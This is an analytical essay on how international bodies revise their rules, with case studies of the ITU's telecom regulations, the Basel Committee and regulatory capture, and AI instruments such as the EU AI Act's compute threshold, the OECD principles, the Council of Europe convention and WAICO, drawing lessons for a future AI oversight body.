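Delegates from 151 states came to Dubai in December 2012 to revise the regulations for the first time in 24 years. They had two weeks to consider 1,275 proposals. ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai* describes long arguments over network security and over spam, which the final text calls "unsolicited bulk electronic communications". Many delegations worried that a rule on spam would bring message content into the treaty, so the conference added a sentence saying that the regulations do not address content. It also replaced the treaty's detailed provisions on payments between networks with a separate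 resolution.

These compromises weren't enough. The members voted to recognise states' right of access to telecommunication services, over the objection that human rights belong to individuals. The United States, Britain, Canada and Australia refused to sign. eWeek's *WCIT Treaty Talks End in Dubai With Walkout of U.S., Allies* attributes the refusals to late wording that would have extended the regulations to the internet.

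The conference's chairman gave the figure of 55 states that did not sign, according to Naharnet's *89 ITU Members Sign Controversial U.N. Telecom Treaty* (2012). eWeek counts the United States and 55 others, which would make 56. Not all of them had rejected the text, since ITU's secretary-general said some governments needed to consult at home first. ITU's list of signatories includes democracies such as Argentina, Brazil and South Korea as well as China, Iran and Russia, so the split was not simply between democracies and autocracies.

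The new regulations took effect on 1 January 2015, but the 1988 version remains in force for states that never accepted them. The Vienna Convention's default rule produces this result when only some parties accept an amendment. Most states at the conference signed, but most internet traffic still went through the countries that had not signed, as CircleID (2012) pointed out at the time.

ITU has since convened three expert groups on the regulations, and they met 16 times between 2017 and January 2026. The last group ended without agreeing on whether to revise the regulations, abolish them or stop discussing them. At the plenipotentiary conference in Doha in November 2026, some members proposed reopening the treaty and others proposed ending the review. ITU's closing announcement left the outcome unclear, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity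 and AI Standards*.

### Should ITU govern the internet?

Supporters of a larger role for ITU argue that without one, most countries have no say. A regional group that includes Russia and several other former Soviet states complained in the expert group's report that some governments write technology treaties in closed groups and then block work on the one open to all countries. The regional group wants a new conference, perhaps in 2028, at which the interested states would revise the regulations for themselves and the others could keep the 1988 version. Other members want the regulations to cover cybersecurity, satellite networks and AI. One participant proposed replacing a clause on call routing with several new provisions, including duties for the builders of AI systems used in telephone networks.

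Opponents reply that a treaty is too inflexible for a market that changes so fast. They also object that only governments vote at a plenipotentiary conference, while companies, engineers and campaign groups attend as observers. The Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) warns that a larger mandate could centralise control over how data travels and split the internet into networks that don't work together. It also opposes making the senders of data pay the networks that deliver it, on the grounds that this would raise costs for small operators and harm users in developing countries.

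Both camps have interests at stake. The Internet Society supports the engineers' body whose work ITU might take over, and governments that want more control at home may welcome a treaty that makes such control look normal. The existing arrangements weren't neutral either. Until 2016, ICANN, which coordinates domain names, worked under a contract with the US government. Alexander, who managed the handover as a US official, says that ending the contract undermined the charge that Washington controlled the internet.

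The opponents' argument about inflexibility is well supported, since members took 24 years to revise the regulations and have disagreed about the result for another 14. But the argument is partly circular. The treaty is inflexible because some members refuse to revise it, and several of those members cite its inflexibility as a reason not to. Their concern about precedent seems more important. The Dubai text on spam said only that states "should endeavour" to take measures, which gave ITU almost no power, but accepting it would have made the next proposal on the internet harder to rule out.

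### Standards from the engineers

By the time governments wrote the 1988 regulations, engineers had built a working internet. It grew out of a network that the US Defense Department started in 1969 and switched to the internet's basic protocols in January 1983. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops most of those protocols, first met in 1986. Anyone can take part without paying a fee or representing a government. The IETF decides by consensus and publishes voluntary standards that anyone can use.

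The IETF gains speed mainly by leaving out steps that a treaty requires. No parliament has to ratify a protocol, and engineers can test a draft in working software while they are still debating it, which exposes mistakes early. But a standard that is published quickly can still be adopted slowly. In the 1990s, the IETF published a replacement for the internet's address system because the existing one would run out of addresses, and networks are still switching to it. ITU's members have a standing resolution that encourages the switch.

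The IETF also lacks the authority to make anyone comply with its standards, so it cannot fine a company that ignores them. Voters cannot remove the people who write the standards. Although IETF meetings are open to everyone, taking part takes time and expertise, so a large company that pays engineers to attend will usually have more influence than a poor country that can't send any.

AI developers could settle technical standards among themselves in the same way, especially while governments argue about which body should govern AI. This would be useful for some purposes, such as agreeing on a common format for reporting test results long before states could ratify one. But voluntary internet standards spread because a network that ignores them cannot connect to the others. A developer that skips a safety test loses nothing comparable, and may release its model sooner. An AI body could let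 engineers write the tests, but governments would still have to require developers to use them.

### Coordination and control

The ITU's radio rules work partly for the same reason internet protocols do. If two neighbouring countries broadcast on the same frequency, both get interference, so each has a reason to follow a shared plan. In Dubai, by contrast, members argued about how much power governments should have over the internet, and any answer would have given some less control than they wanted.

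Procedure may explain part of the radio side's success. Its members meet every few years and make small changes, whereas the telephone side left its treaty unchanged for a generation and then tried to update everything at once. A regular cycle might have made the Dubai conference less contentious. But members have since met regularly in the expert groups for almost a decade and are no closer to agreement, so procedure can't fully explain the difference.

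Radio conferences also face serious conflicts of interest. In 2019, the owners of weather satellites and mobile networks wanted incompatible limits on how much power a mast may leak, and a lot of money was at stake. They could compromise because the limit was a number, so the conference could choose a value between the two positions and tighten it later. Compromise is much harder on whether governments should make rules for the internet at all.

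Some disputes over AI are of the first kind, such as how soon a developer must report an incident. States could bargain over the deadline, and a regular conference could change it as they gained experience. A dispute over whether an international body may stop a country from training a model is closer to the one in Dubai. If founders put both questions in one treaty with the usual amendment rules, a split over the second could leave two versions of the whole treaty in force, including the reporting rules that everyone had accepted.

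## Case history: bank capital rules and the influence of banks

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets capital rules for the world's large banks without a treaty. Central banks and bank supervisors run it, and its standards have no legal force until each member puts them into national law. The Committee can therefore revise a standard without waiting for ratification, and a disagreement can't leave two versions of a treaty in force, as happened at the ITU. But Lall (2012) argues in *From failure to failure* that large banks steered both main revisions of the rules, in 2004 and 2010. If so, a body that can change its rules easily may still make them worse.

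### Capture or persuasion?

The political scientists Walter Mattli and Ngaire Woods say a regulator is captured when the interests it regulates control it in practice and use that control to enrich themselves at society's expense. Lall applies this definition to the Basel Committee. A few powerful governments can also capture an international body, often on behalf of companies based in their countries.

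Lobbying is the most visible way for companies to influence regulators. A company can also supply the data and models that a regulator depends on, so the regulator sees risks only as the company measures them. People who move between regulators and firms take their contacts and habits of thought with them, and some may avoid annoying a future employer. These kinds of influence don't require bribery. *The Political Economy of Basle II* describes a "capture of minds", in which regulators come to share the bankers' view because the bankers know more.

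Regulators may agree with a company because it made a good argument, so agreement alone doesn't show capture. Capture is a better explanation if regulators changed their minds against their own analysts' advice, or if those who side with large firms are mainly former employees of those firms. *The Political Economy of Basle II* suggests comparing what regulators regulate with where markets fail. An AI body that wrote long rules on chatbot politeness and none on dangerous capabilities would do badly on this test, though the cause could be a mistake rather than capture.

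### From fixed weights to the banks' own models

A bank's capital is mostly its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before the bank fails. Banks usually prefer to hold less of it because borrowing is cheaper, partly for tax reasons and partly because lenders expect governments to rescue large banks.

The Committee's 1988 accord required banks to hold capital equal to at least 8% of their assets, after weighting each asset for risk. Government bonds had a weight of zero and loans to companies had a weight of 100%. A bank with $100 million of company loans therefore needed $8 million of capital for them ($100 million × 100% × 8%).

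A bank needed the same $8 million in capital whether the borrower was a secure company or a shaky one. This gave banks a reason to choose riskier loans, which paid more interest for the same capital. Banks also moved loans off their books by packaging them into securities. Capital levels rose in the early 1990s and were falling again by the end of the decade. The rule had become outdated partly because banks had adapted to it, as AI developers could adapt to a compute threshold.

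In 1998 the Committee began a review meant to keep capital in the banking system at or above its existing level. The result, the Basel II accord of 2004, let large banks estimate the risk of their loans with their own models. Smaller banks used fixed weights linked to the grades that credit rating agencies give borrowers.

Suppose a large bank's model implies a weight of 50% for the same $100 million of company loans. The bank then needs only $100 million × 50% × 8% = $4 million in capital. If the borrowers are as safe as the model implies, the old rule required more capital than necessary. If the model underestimates the risk, the bank has half the buffer it should have, and a regulator who relies on the same model may not notice.

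The Committee's 2006 study found that required capital would fall by up to 26.7% at banks using the advanced models and rise by 1.7% at banks using the standard approach. Large banks also got lower risk weights than banks using the standard approach for securities made from packaged loans, even when both relied on the same outside rating. The table applies the 8% rule to the weights Lall reports.

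| Rating of $100 million of securities | Capital under the standard approach | Capital under the approach for large banks |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | $1.6 million | $0.56 million |
| A | $4 million | $0.96 million |
| BBB+ | $8 million | $2.8 million |

### Who shaped the 2004 rules?

Lall argues that large banks were able to shape the rules because they reached the regulators first. The Institute of International Finance (IIF), which lobbies for large American and European banks, learned of the Committee's plans through personal contacts. A former chairman of the Committee had helped found the IIF, and William McDonough, who chaired the Committee for most of the work on Basel II, was a close friend of the IIF's managing director. Once regulators and banks had put work into an approach, it was hard to abandon, so latecomers had little influence.

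To test this, Lall traced the negotiations through Committee documents, press releases and interviews. By November 1997, the IIF was asking for recognition of banks' own models. In 1998, economists at the Bank of England warned of "significant hurdles", and two at the Federal Reserve found that American banks' rating systems were less advanced than people had assumed. The Committee's first draft, in 1999, gave the idea only a few paragraphs. By mid-2000, after more lobbying, every member supported it. Small banks and the central banks of India and China objected after the second draft came out in 2001, but by then the models were an established part of the accord. When five developing countries protested in 2002, McDonough accused them of trying to "derail the whole process".

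The Committee's treatment of trading losses is harder to defend. It let banks use models that estimate a daily loss they should exceed on only one day in a hundred. Around the time of the first draft, the American bank Bankers Trust reported that its losses had exceeded its estimate on five days in one quarter. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so with an accurate model the bank should have expected fewer than one such day. The Committee had accepted these models in the mid-1990s and, according to Lall, did not reconsider that decision.

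This is good evidence that the banks asked for certain changes and got them, but weaker evidence that their requests caused the changes, because the 1988 weights were crude and regulators had their own reasons to want something more precise. Lall also concentrates on provisions where the industry won.

*Transnational regulatory capture* (Young, 2012) used archives and interviews with participants to study the same accord, and found that the lobbyists' unprecedented access did not always give them influence. When it did, their influence sometimes made the rules stricter. *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (Young, 2010) compared lobbying campaigns at the international level and in five countries, using case histories, regressions and a method for finding combinations of conditions that lead to success. It found that no single condition was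 enough for a campaign to succeed, and that conflict between businesses strongly affected the results. The finding about conflict fits the experience of the ozone panels, where engineers from competing industries could check each other's claims.

These findings are evidence against the view that banks controlled the Committee, but they are compatible with large banks having won some important arguments because they joined early. In *The Political Economy of Financial Regulation*, Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues (2022) used leaked records to compare the positions of regulators from the United States, Britain, Germany, France and Japan with those of their countries' banks. Regulators were 30% more likely to oppose a proposal if their largest domestic banks opposed it. Smaller banks' views had no detectable effect, even when those banks together had a larger share of the domestic market. The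 link was strongest for regulators who had worked at large banks.

The last result is the best statistical evidence of capture here, because a regulator's concern for the national economy would not obviously depend on their previous job. But Haselmann and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot clearly separate capture from other explanations. Former bankers may understand a large bank's problems better, and a regulator can reasonably worry more about one huge bank than about hundreds of small ones.

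The same study found that members weakened, delayed or dropped 11 of 30 proposals across the 2004 and post-crisis rules. Because the Committee decides unanimously, firms could obstruct a rule by winning over just one member.

### After the 2008 crisis

The crisis discredited much of Basel II, and banks made some of their largest losses on highly rated securities for which the accord had required very little capital. In September 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, told the Committee to write new rules by the end of 2010. The Committee published proposals in December 2009 and the final version, Basel III, in December 2010. The process took about 15 months, less than the two years ICAO typically needs for an aviation standard.

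Basel III raised the minimum for the safest kind of capital from 2% to 4.5% of risk-weighted assets, plus a further buffer. It also introduced a leverage ratio, which requires capital of at least 3% of total assets, regardless of risk weights. Before the crisis, some large banks had reported capital ratios of 10% while their equity was only 2% of their unweighted assets. This is possible if a bank's models reduce the average risk weight to 20%. A bank with $100 billion of assets then has $20 billion of risk-weighted assets, so $2 billion of equity gives it a capital ratio of 10%. A 3% leverage ratio would have required that bank to hold $3 billion.

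Lall considers Basel III another failure. The IIF had estimated that raising capital requirements by two percentage points would reduce economic output by 3.1% by 2015, while the Committee and another international body put the loss at 0.38% over five years. The Committee still chose fairly low minimums and gave banks until 2019 to meet them in full. It had its own estimate, so a lack of independent figures can't explain the result.

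But Commain (2022) points out that Basel III also introduced demanding tools the industry had strongly opposed. In addition, Lall was writing before the reforms were complete. The leverage ratio, which was not due to become binding until at least 2018, is now one of the standards the Committee checks for in members' laws.

In 2017 the Committee added an output floor, which prevents a bank's models from reducing its total requirement below 72.5% of what the standard approach would give. If the standard approach gives $8 billion and the bank's models give $4 billion, the bank needs $5.8 billion. If its models give $7 billion, the floor has no effect. *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks* reports a projection that the floor will determine the requirements of almost a quarter of banks by 2028, up from 6% at the end of 2021.

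The floor was contentious. Haselmann and colleagues quote Andreas Dombret, a senior German regulator, who called such a floor reasonable in October 2015 but argued against it in November 2016. They connect his change of position to the interests of Germany's largest bank.

### Quick to agree, slow to apply

Members were supposed to apply the 2017 reforms from January 2022, but the pandemic delayed the start by a year, and some elements have a five-year phase-in. According to the Basel Committee, by the end of September 2025 the floor was in effect in about 80% of member jurisdictions, but the revised rules on trading risks in fewer than 40%. *Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall* reports that only about a third had fully applied every revised standard. Britain has postponed its rules until January 2027, according to JD Supra.

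American regulators abandoned their 2023 proposal and issued a new one in March 2026, according to R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). The new version would reduce large banks' required capital by about 5%, while an earlier version could have raised it by 20%, according to CFi.CN's *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利* (2026). Schroeder's *Fed set to finalize 'Basel' bank capital rules by end of year* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, who leads supervision at the Federal Reserve, testified on 1 December that she expected a final vote by the end of the year.

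Banks welcomed the American reversal, but this doesn't prove they captured the regulators. According to Forvis Mazars' *Basel III*, people had come to see the existing American rules as too complex and stricter than the international standard required. The delay does show a limit of working without a treaty. The Committee can agree on a standard quickly, but each member then has to write its own rules, and domestic banks can lobby again. The Committee reviews members' rules and publishes the results, with further reviews planned until 2030, but it can't make a member comply.

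### Independence from governments

A regulator that keeps companies at a distance may still do what a few governments want. *Beyond Institutional Design* (Lall 2017) examined whether international organisations perform better when their staff have more autonomy from states. It covered 53 organisations, mostly in fields such as development, health and humanitarian aid. Five governments had rated how well these organisations met their goals, used their money and responded to the people and groups they dealt with.

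Lall surveyed the heads of all 53 organisations and scored each organisation's actual autonomy out of six. An organisation scored higher if its staff proposed policies, drafted the budget and prepared the governing body's agenda, if the governing body decided by majority, and if more of the organisation's money came from sources other than governments. Lall gave each organisation a second score for the same features, based on its written rules.

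Actual autonomy was clearly associated with better performance in five of six statistical tests, while autonomy on paper showed no such association in any of them. In the test that averaged all the ratings, each additional point of actual autonomy went with a performance score 0.11 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The two autonomy scores were only weakly related, so an AI body's founding treaty could give its staff the right to set the agenda without stopping powerful members from setting it informally.

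The comparison can't show whether autonomy or good performance came first, because governments may leave an organisation alone when it already performs well. The sample also contained few bodies that regulate powerful companies, and the autonomy score counts any income from outside government as independence. Private donations may well free a food aid agency from its member states, but an AI inspectorate funded by voluntary payments from developers would score well while becoming dependent on the companies it inspected.

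Lall also argues that technical work protects staff from interference, because governments struggle to challenge policies they don't understand. But at the Basel Committee, complexity kept national legislatures from checking the rules and helped the banks. Complexity seems to favour whoever understands the subject best. For AI, that will be the developers unless the oversight body has comparable expertise of its own.

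### Safeguards for an AI body

An AI body should be able to test models itself, with its own staff, computers and secret test questions. The Basel case suggests that this is necessary but not enough, since the Committee adopted the banks' models even though central bank economists had already doubted them. The body could publish its testers' findings and require its board to respond in writing whenever it overrules them.

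An international AI body could still use developers' own test results, within limits. Suppose the standard rule requires 100 hours of outside testing, and a developer can reduce this by submitting good results from its own tests. A floor like Basel's would keep the requirement from falling below 72.5 hours. The body could also keep one simple rule that no developer's data can change, such as a duty to report every training run above a certain size. Simple rules invite evasion, as the 1988 capital rule did, so the body would have to revise this one too.

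An international AI body could reduce the advantage of arriving early by disclosing its meetings with companies, releasing drafts to everyone at the same time, and paying for poorer countries and public-interest groups to take part from the start. AI companies, like banks, have been involved early. Microsoft hosted a workshop on models for international AI institutions in October 2023, and its chief responsible AI officer served in a personal capacity on the United Nations' advisory body on AI. This isn't evidence of capture, and the companies' knowledge may have been useful, but groups that join after the main choices have been made will have less chance to change them.

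Funding an international AI body from both governments and companies would make it harder for any one of them to threaten its budget. Member states could pay part of it, and developers could pay compulsory fees under a fixed formula, with no say in how the body spends them. If no contributor supplied more than 10%, the body could manage without any one of them. This cap would be difficult to meet at first, because a few countries and companies have most of the money in AI.

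Lall expects early arrival at the negotiations to matter much less when well-informed legislators must approve an agreement, because they can still reject what the first arrivals negotiated. Tacit acceptance would remove much of that check from an AI treaty. As a compromise, the treaty body could be allowed to tighten technical rules quickly but required to seek public comment and wait longer before loosening them. This wouldn't stop every kind of capture, since a large developer may welcome a requirement that its smaller rivals can't afford to meet.

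## The record so far: how AI laws and treaties provide for change

EU lawmakers adopted the AI Act, a binding law with detailed rules for AI developers, in June 2024. They expected some of those rules to become outdated, so they let the European Commission, the EU's executive, update certain figures and lists without a new law. Governments have also agreed on three international texts that provide for change in very different ways. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, has a set of AI principles. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a convention on AI. In July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed.

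### A figure the Commission can change

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". They must test these models for serious dangers, report incidents and guard the models against theft. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are simple calculations such as multiplying two numbers.

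A developer that reaches the figure must tell the Commission within two weeks, but it can argue that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It considers factors such as test results and the number of users.

Article 51 also requires the Commission to change the figure when better algorithms or hardware make it outdated. The Commission does this by delegated act, a rule that lawmakers authorise it to make within set limits. It consults experts from the member states, adopts the change, and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national ministers vote. Either can block the change by objecting within three months, or six if one of them asks for more time. Parliament can object only with a majority of all its members (361 of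 720). If neither objects, the new figure applies throughout the EU.

This is much like tacit acceptance in shipping, except that no government can opt out. The Commission's authority to make these changes lasts until August 2029, then renews automatically for five years unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either can also revoke it sooner. An AI treaty could give its secretariat a similar power for a fixed term, which states might accept more readily than a permanent transfer.

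Under this narrow power, the Commission can change the figure, add benchmarks, and revise the list of high-risk uses within areas that the Act already names, such as employment and education. To ban a practice or add a new area, Parliament and the Council have to amend the Act itself.

Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the July 2026 amendments as the first formal amendments since the Act was adopted. So the Commission did not change the figure for just over two years, even though developers' methods kept improving.

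### How a compute threshold ages

Suppose the computing needed to reach a given ability falls threefold a year. An ability that took 10²⁵ operations, the Act's reporting threshold, when the Act was new would take about 3.3 × 10²⁴ a year later. After two years, a developer could match a model that had been at the threshold with about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, or 11% of the original computing, and would not have to report the new model.

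The threefold rate is illustrative but close to a published estimate. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months.

| Time for the computing needed to halve | Fall in one year | Operations needed after two years for what first took 10²⁵ |
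|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 7.6 months (the example above) | 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 3.6 × 10²³ |

Because the range is so wide, the right figure after two years is uncertain by a factor of about eight. The estimate also uses data from 2012 to 2023 on how well models predict text, so it may be a poor guide to how fast the compute needed for dangerous abilities is falling now.

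The Commission could defend either raising or lowering the threshold. The Act defines the capabilities it is concerned with by comparison with the most advanced models, and those use more computing each year. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, a threshold meant to single out the leading models should rise to 1.6 × 10²⁶ after two years. Over the same period, a threshold meant to catch a fixed level of ability should fall to 1.1 × 10²⁴, which is 144 times smaller.

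The choice depends on what the threshold is for. A novice who wants help making a biological weapon gains as much from a given model whether or not better ones exist, which is a reason to keep the level of ability fixed. But unfamiliar dangers will probably appear first in the most advanced models, and defenders have time to prepare for what older models can do. A falling threshold would also cover more and more small developers. Founders of an AI body should settle this in the treaty. Otherwise its members will repeat the argument whenever someone proposes a technical update, and a state that wants weaker rules can present a higher threshold as a routine change.

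### Computing that the threshold does not count

The AI Act's figure covers the computing used to build a model before its release, including fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. It leaves out the computing used when customers run the model. This omission matters more now that many models work through a problem at length before answering, because more computing at this stage can produce much better answers.

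Working on a single problem takes a model very little computation compared with the threshold. By a common rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per parameter (the numbers it learns in training) for each word or piece of a word it produces. A model with 100 billion parameters that writes ten million such pieces while working on one problem uses about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or one five-millionth of 10²⁵. A user could run a thousand times as much computation and still reach only one five-thousandth of the threshold. The way people set a model up also affects its performance, as GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

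Regulators could count the computing used after release, but a simple total would mostly measure popularity. A chatbot that helps millions of pupils with homework would pass the threshold long before a dangerous model with ten users. A limit on the computing used for any single task would make more sense. However, a user could split the task into parts, and nobody could enforce the limit on models that people run on their own machines.

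### Why keep a threshold at all

A threshold is useful because a developer knows roughly how much computing it will use before training starts. A developer with 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, will reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. A regulator can check that calculation against purchase records and electricity bills, whereas test results exist only once there is a model. A threshold also spares most small companies the cost of proving that their models are harmless.

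Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that regulators should use computing as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, but should not base the heaviest duties on it alone. Sara Hooker is more sceptical, arguing in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between computing and risk is uncertain and keeps changing, so a fixed threshold will probably miss important risks.

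Hooker is right about the figure, but the objection is weaker when the threshold is used as a first filter than when it alone decides how a model is regulated. If crossing the threshold only obliges a developer to report and run tests, the developer of a harmless large model loses some time. A dangerous small model is the harder problem, because it falls below the threshold and so isn't flagged to the regulator. The Commission's power to designate smaller models helps only if somebody notices them. An AI body would therefore need a second way to identify models, such as a duty to report any model that passes certain capability tests, however little computing went into it.

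### What the EU changed in its first two years

The Commission proposed a package of amendments to the AI Act in November 2025, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) recounts. The final regulation is dated 8 July 2026. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, it entered into force on 27 July, six days before a large group of duties was due to apply.

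| Part of the AI Act | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models, including systemic risk | August 2025 | No change |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Two additional banned practices | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
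| High-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The timetable for the rules on the largest models did not change, according to the National Law Review. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, lists the duties that began on 2 December 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments also gave the AI Office, the Commission's specialist unit, a larger role in enforcement and made it easier for developers to process personal data when checking for bias.

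The EU took about eight months to amend the law, from proposal to entry into force. That is much faster than the two years ICAO takes for an aviation standard, even though the EU was changing the main text of a law. It could move this quickly because majorities in Parliament and among ministers bind all 27 member states, without ratification or opt-outs. Few states outside the EU would give an AI body that much power, so the case shows what is possible among governments that already make much of their law together.

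The speed served mainly to postpone rules. The Commission argued for delay largely because the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were late. That is a sensible reason, but it has more to do with Europe's preparations than with any discovery about AI. Because of the delay, a company that prepared early for August 2026 gained little by it, and may prepare more slowly for December 2027.

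Regulatory capture is at most part of the explanation for the delay. Companies benefited from it, but the same package banned two more practices, strengthened the AI Office and kept the duties of the most powerful developers in place. A better test of capture will come if the standards are late again as the new dates approach.

### The OECD's quick revision

The OECD's members adopted their AI principles in 2019 in a legally non-binding recommendation. It defined AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives" and producing predictions, recommendations or decisions, which described a credit-scoring program well but a chatbot poorly. In November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, the members changed the definition to cover "explicit or implicit objectives", because a system can learn objectives from its data that nobody wrote down. They also added "content" to the list of outputs.

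In May 2024 they revised the principles too. The new version says that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that threatens to cause undue harm, and it says more about false information.

The OECD normally decides by unanimity, the rule that causes the most difficulty elsewhere. It could still act quickly because a recommendation needs no ratification and creates no duty a court could enforce, so governments had little reason to hold out. Its members are also fairly similar and do not include China or Russia. The revision is therefore weak evidence that states could agree as quickly on binding limits.

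A non-binding text can still affect binding ones. The AI Act uses much of the OECD's revised 2023 definition, and Article 2 of the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (Council of the European Union, 2024) repeats it almost word for word. If the OECD changes its definition again, the convention will keep the 2023 wording until its own parties amend it. A treaty could avoid this by referring to the OECD's latest version instead of copying the text. But parliaments would then be consenting to future wording they had not seen, and countries outside the OECD would have no vote on it.

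### The Council of Europe's convention

The convention opened for signature in September 2024. It requires its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets out broad principles such as transparency and accountability. It does not cover national defence or most research on systems that are not yet available for use, and states may exempt activities that protect their national security. It would therefore largely leave out the frontier AI risks that worry people most, such as a dangerous model that a company has trained but not released.

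Article 28 makes the convention hard to amend. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the Council of Europe's member governments, must approve a change, and every party must then accept it before it takes effect. This is a hard veto in Bélanger and Morin's terms. Parties from outside the Council of Europe would have no vote in the Committee of Ministers, but any of them could stop an amendment by not accepting it.

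The Council of Europe's AI convention is not yet in force, so there is nothing to amend so far. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, Britain and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so none of those three had been made more than two years after the first signatures.

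The convention can also adapt in other ways. Under its preamble, the convention is a framework that states may supplement with further instruments, so willing parties could add a protocol on a new danger without everyone's consent. Once the convention is in force, a Conference of the Parties will discuss amendments and technological developments. The Conference has no fixed schedule and meets when the Council of Europe's secretary general thinks it necessary, or when a majority of parties or the Committee of Ministers asks. A fixed schedule like that of the ITU's radio conferences seems safer for a technology that changes this fast.

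The most flexible part of the convention concerns private companies. Each party declares how it will deal with the risks that companies create, and may amend its declaration at any time. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles to companies directly, while Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". The EU declared that it would apply the principles to companies through the AI Act. Less than two months later, it adopted the amendments that postponed the Act's high-risk duties, which changed how it will meet the convention without any action by the other signatories. This arrangement lets a treaty keep up with national law, but it also lets a party weaken what it does in practice while the treaty's text stays the same.

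### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more countries (Dominica, Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam) signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the Chinese government counted 38 founding members, Xinhua reported.

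The organisation, which deals only with civilian AI, is meant to widen access to the technology, help poorer countries build skills, and coordinate national strategies and technical standards. It has no inspectors and, so far, no rules for developers. Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law who has analysed the agreement, thinks it could later produce binding principles or guidelines without a new treaty. If so, its voting rules are more important than they seem from its present tasks.

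The agreement creates two organs, a Secretariat and a Council of all members. The Council can meet if two-thirds of the members attend. It tries to reach consensus, and if that fails, it decides by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting.

| Number of members | Members needed for a meeting | Votes needed if only that many attend and all vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 |
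| 38 | 26 | 18 |

Magliveras puts the middle figure at 13, but 13 of 20 is 65%, which is slightly too few. Even at 14, fewer than half of the members could pass a decision that the rest oppose, if enough of them stayed away.

The case in the top row is possible because the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. China became the first to ratify when its legislature approved the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua. The agreement then needed two more. Magliveras warns that with three members, a single vote could decide a question. That could happen only if the other member present abstained, since two-thirds of two votes rounds up to two. The concern is still reasonable, because the first three members could write the Council's rules of procedure and financial regulations and elect its chair before the other signatories had a vote. Later members would have to persuade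 them to reopen those decisions. Large banks gained a similar advantage at the Basel Committee by arriving early.

A low ratification threshold does let an institution start sooner. WAICO could start work within months of signature, while the Council of Europe's convention has waited more than two years for five ratifications. The founders of an AI body could get most of this speed without the risk by letting the first few members begin technical work but delaying the permanent rules until, say, half of the signatories had ratified.

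Magliveras describes the WAICO agreement's provisions on voting, finance and withdrawal, but no procedure for amending it. If a treaty has no such procedure, the Vienna Convention's default rules apply, and an amendment does not bind a member that rejects it. WAICO may seldom need amendments, because its purposes are broad and its Council can set up subsidiary bodies and working groups on its own. A member that dislikes WAICO's direction can leave with at least a year's notice.

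Its funding rules are similarly open. Besides members' contributions, WAICO may take money from companies, individuals and other governments if the Council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's purposes. The Council itself would judge whether it does. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, written for European standards bodies, notes that most members have limited technological capabilities and asks whether they will end up adopting Chinese-led standards. If China supplies most of the experts and drafts, that could happen without anyone breaking a rule or losing a vote.

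### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Who adopts a change | When it takes effect | Whom it covers | Source of expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, compute threshold | The Commission | After three to six months, unless Parliament or the Council of the EU objects | Developers that offer models in the EU | AI Office, national experts, scientific panel |
| AI Act, main text | Parliament and the Council of the EU, by majority | On the date in the amending law | All 27 member states | Commission staff and consultations |
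| OECD principles | All members | On adoption | Nobody legally | OECD staff and expert groups |
| Council of Europe convention | Committee of Ministers | After every party accepts it | All parties | No standing body; the Conference may propose ways to involve experts |
| WAICO, Council decisions | All members, or two-thirds of those voting | Not before the agreement has three ratifications | States that have joined | None named; the Council may create working groups |

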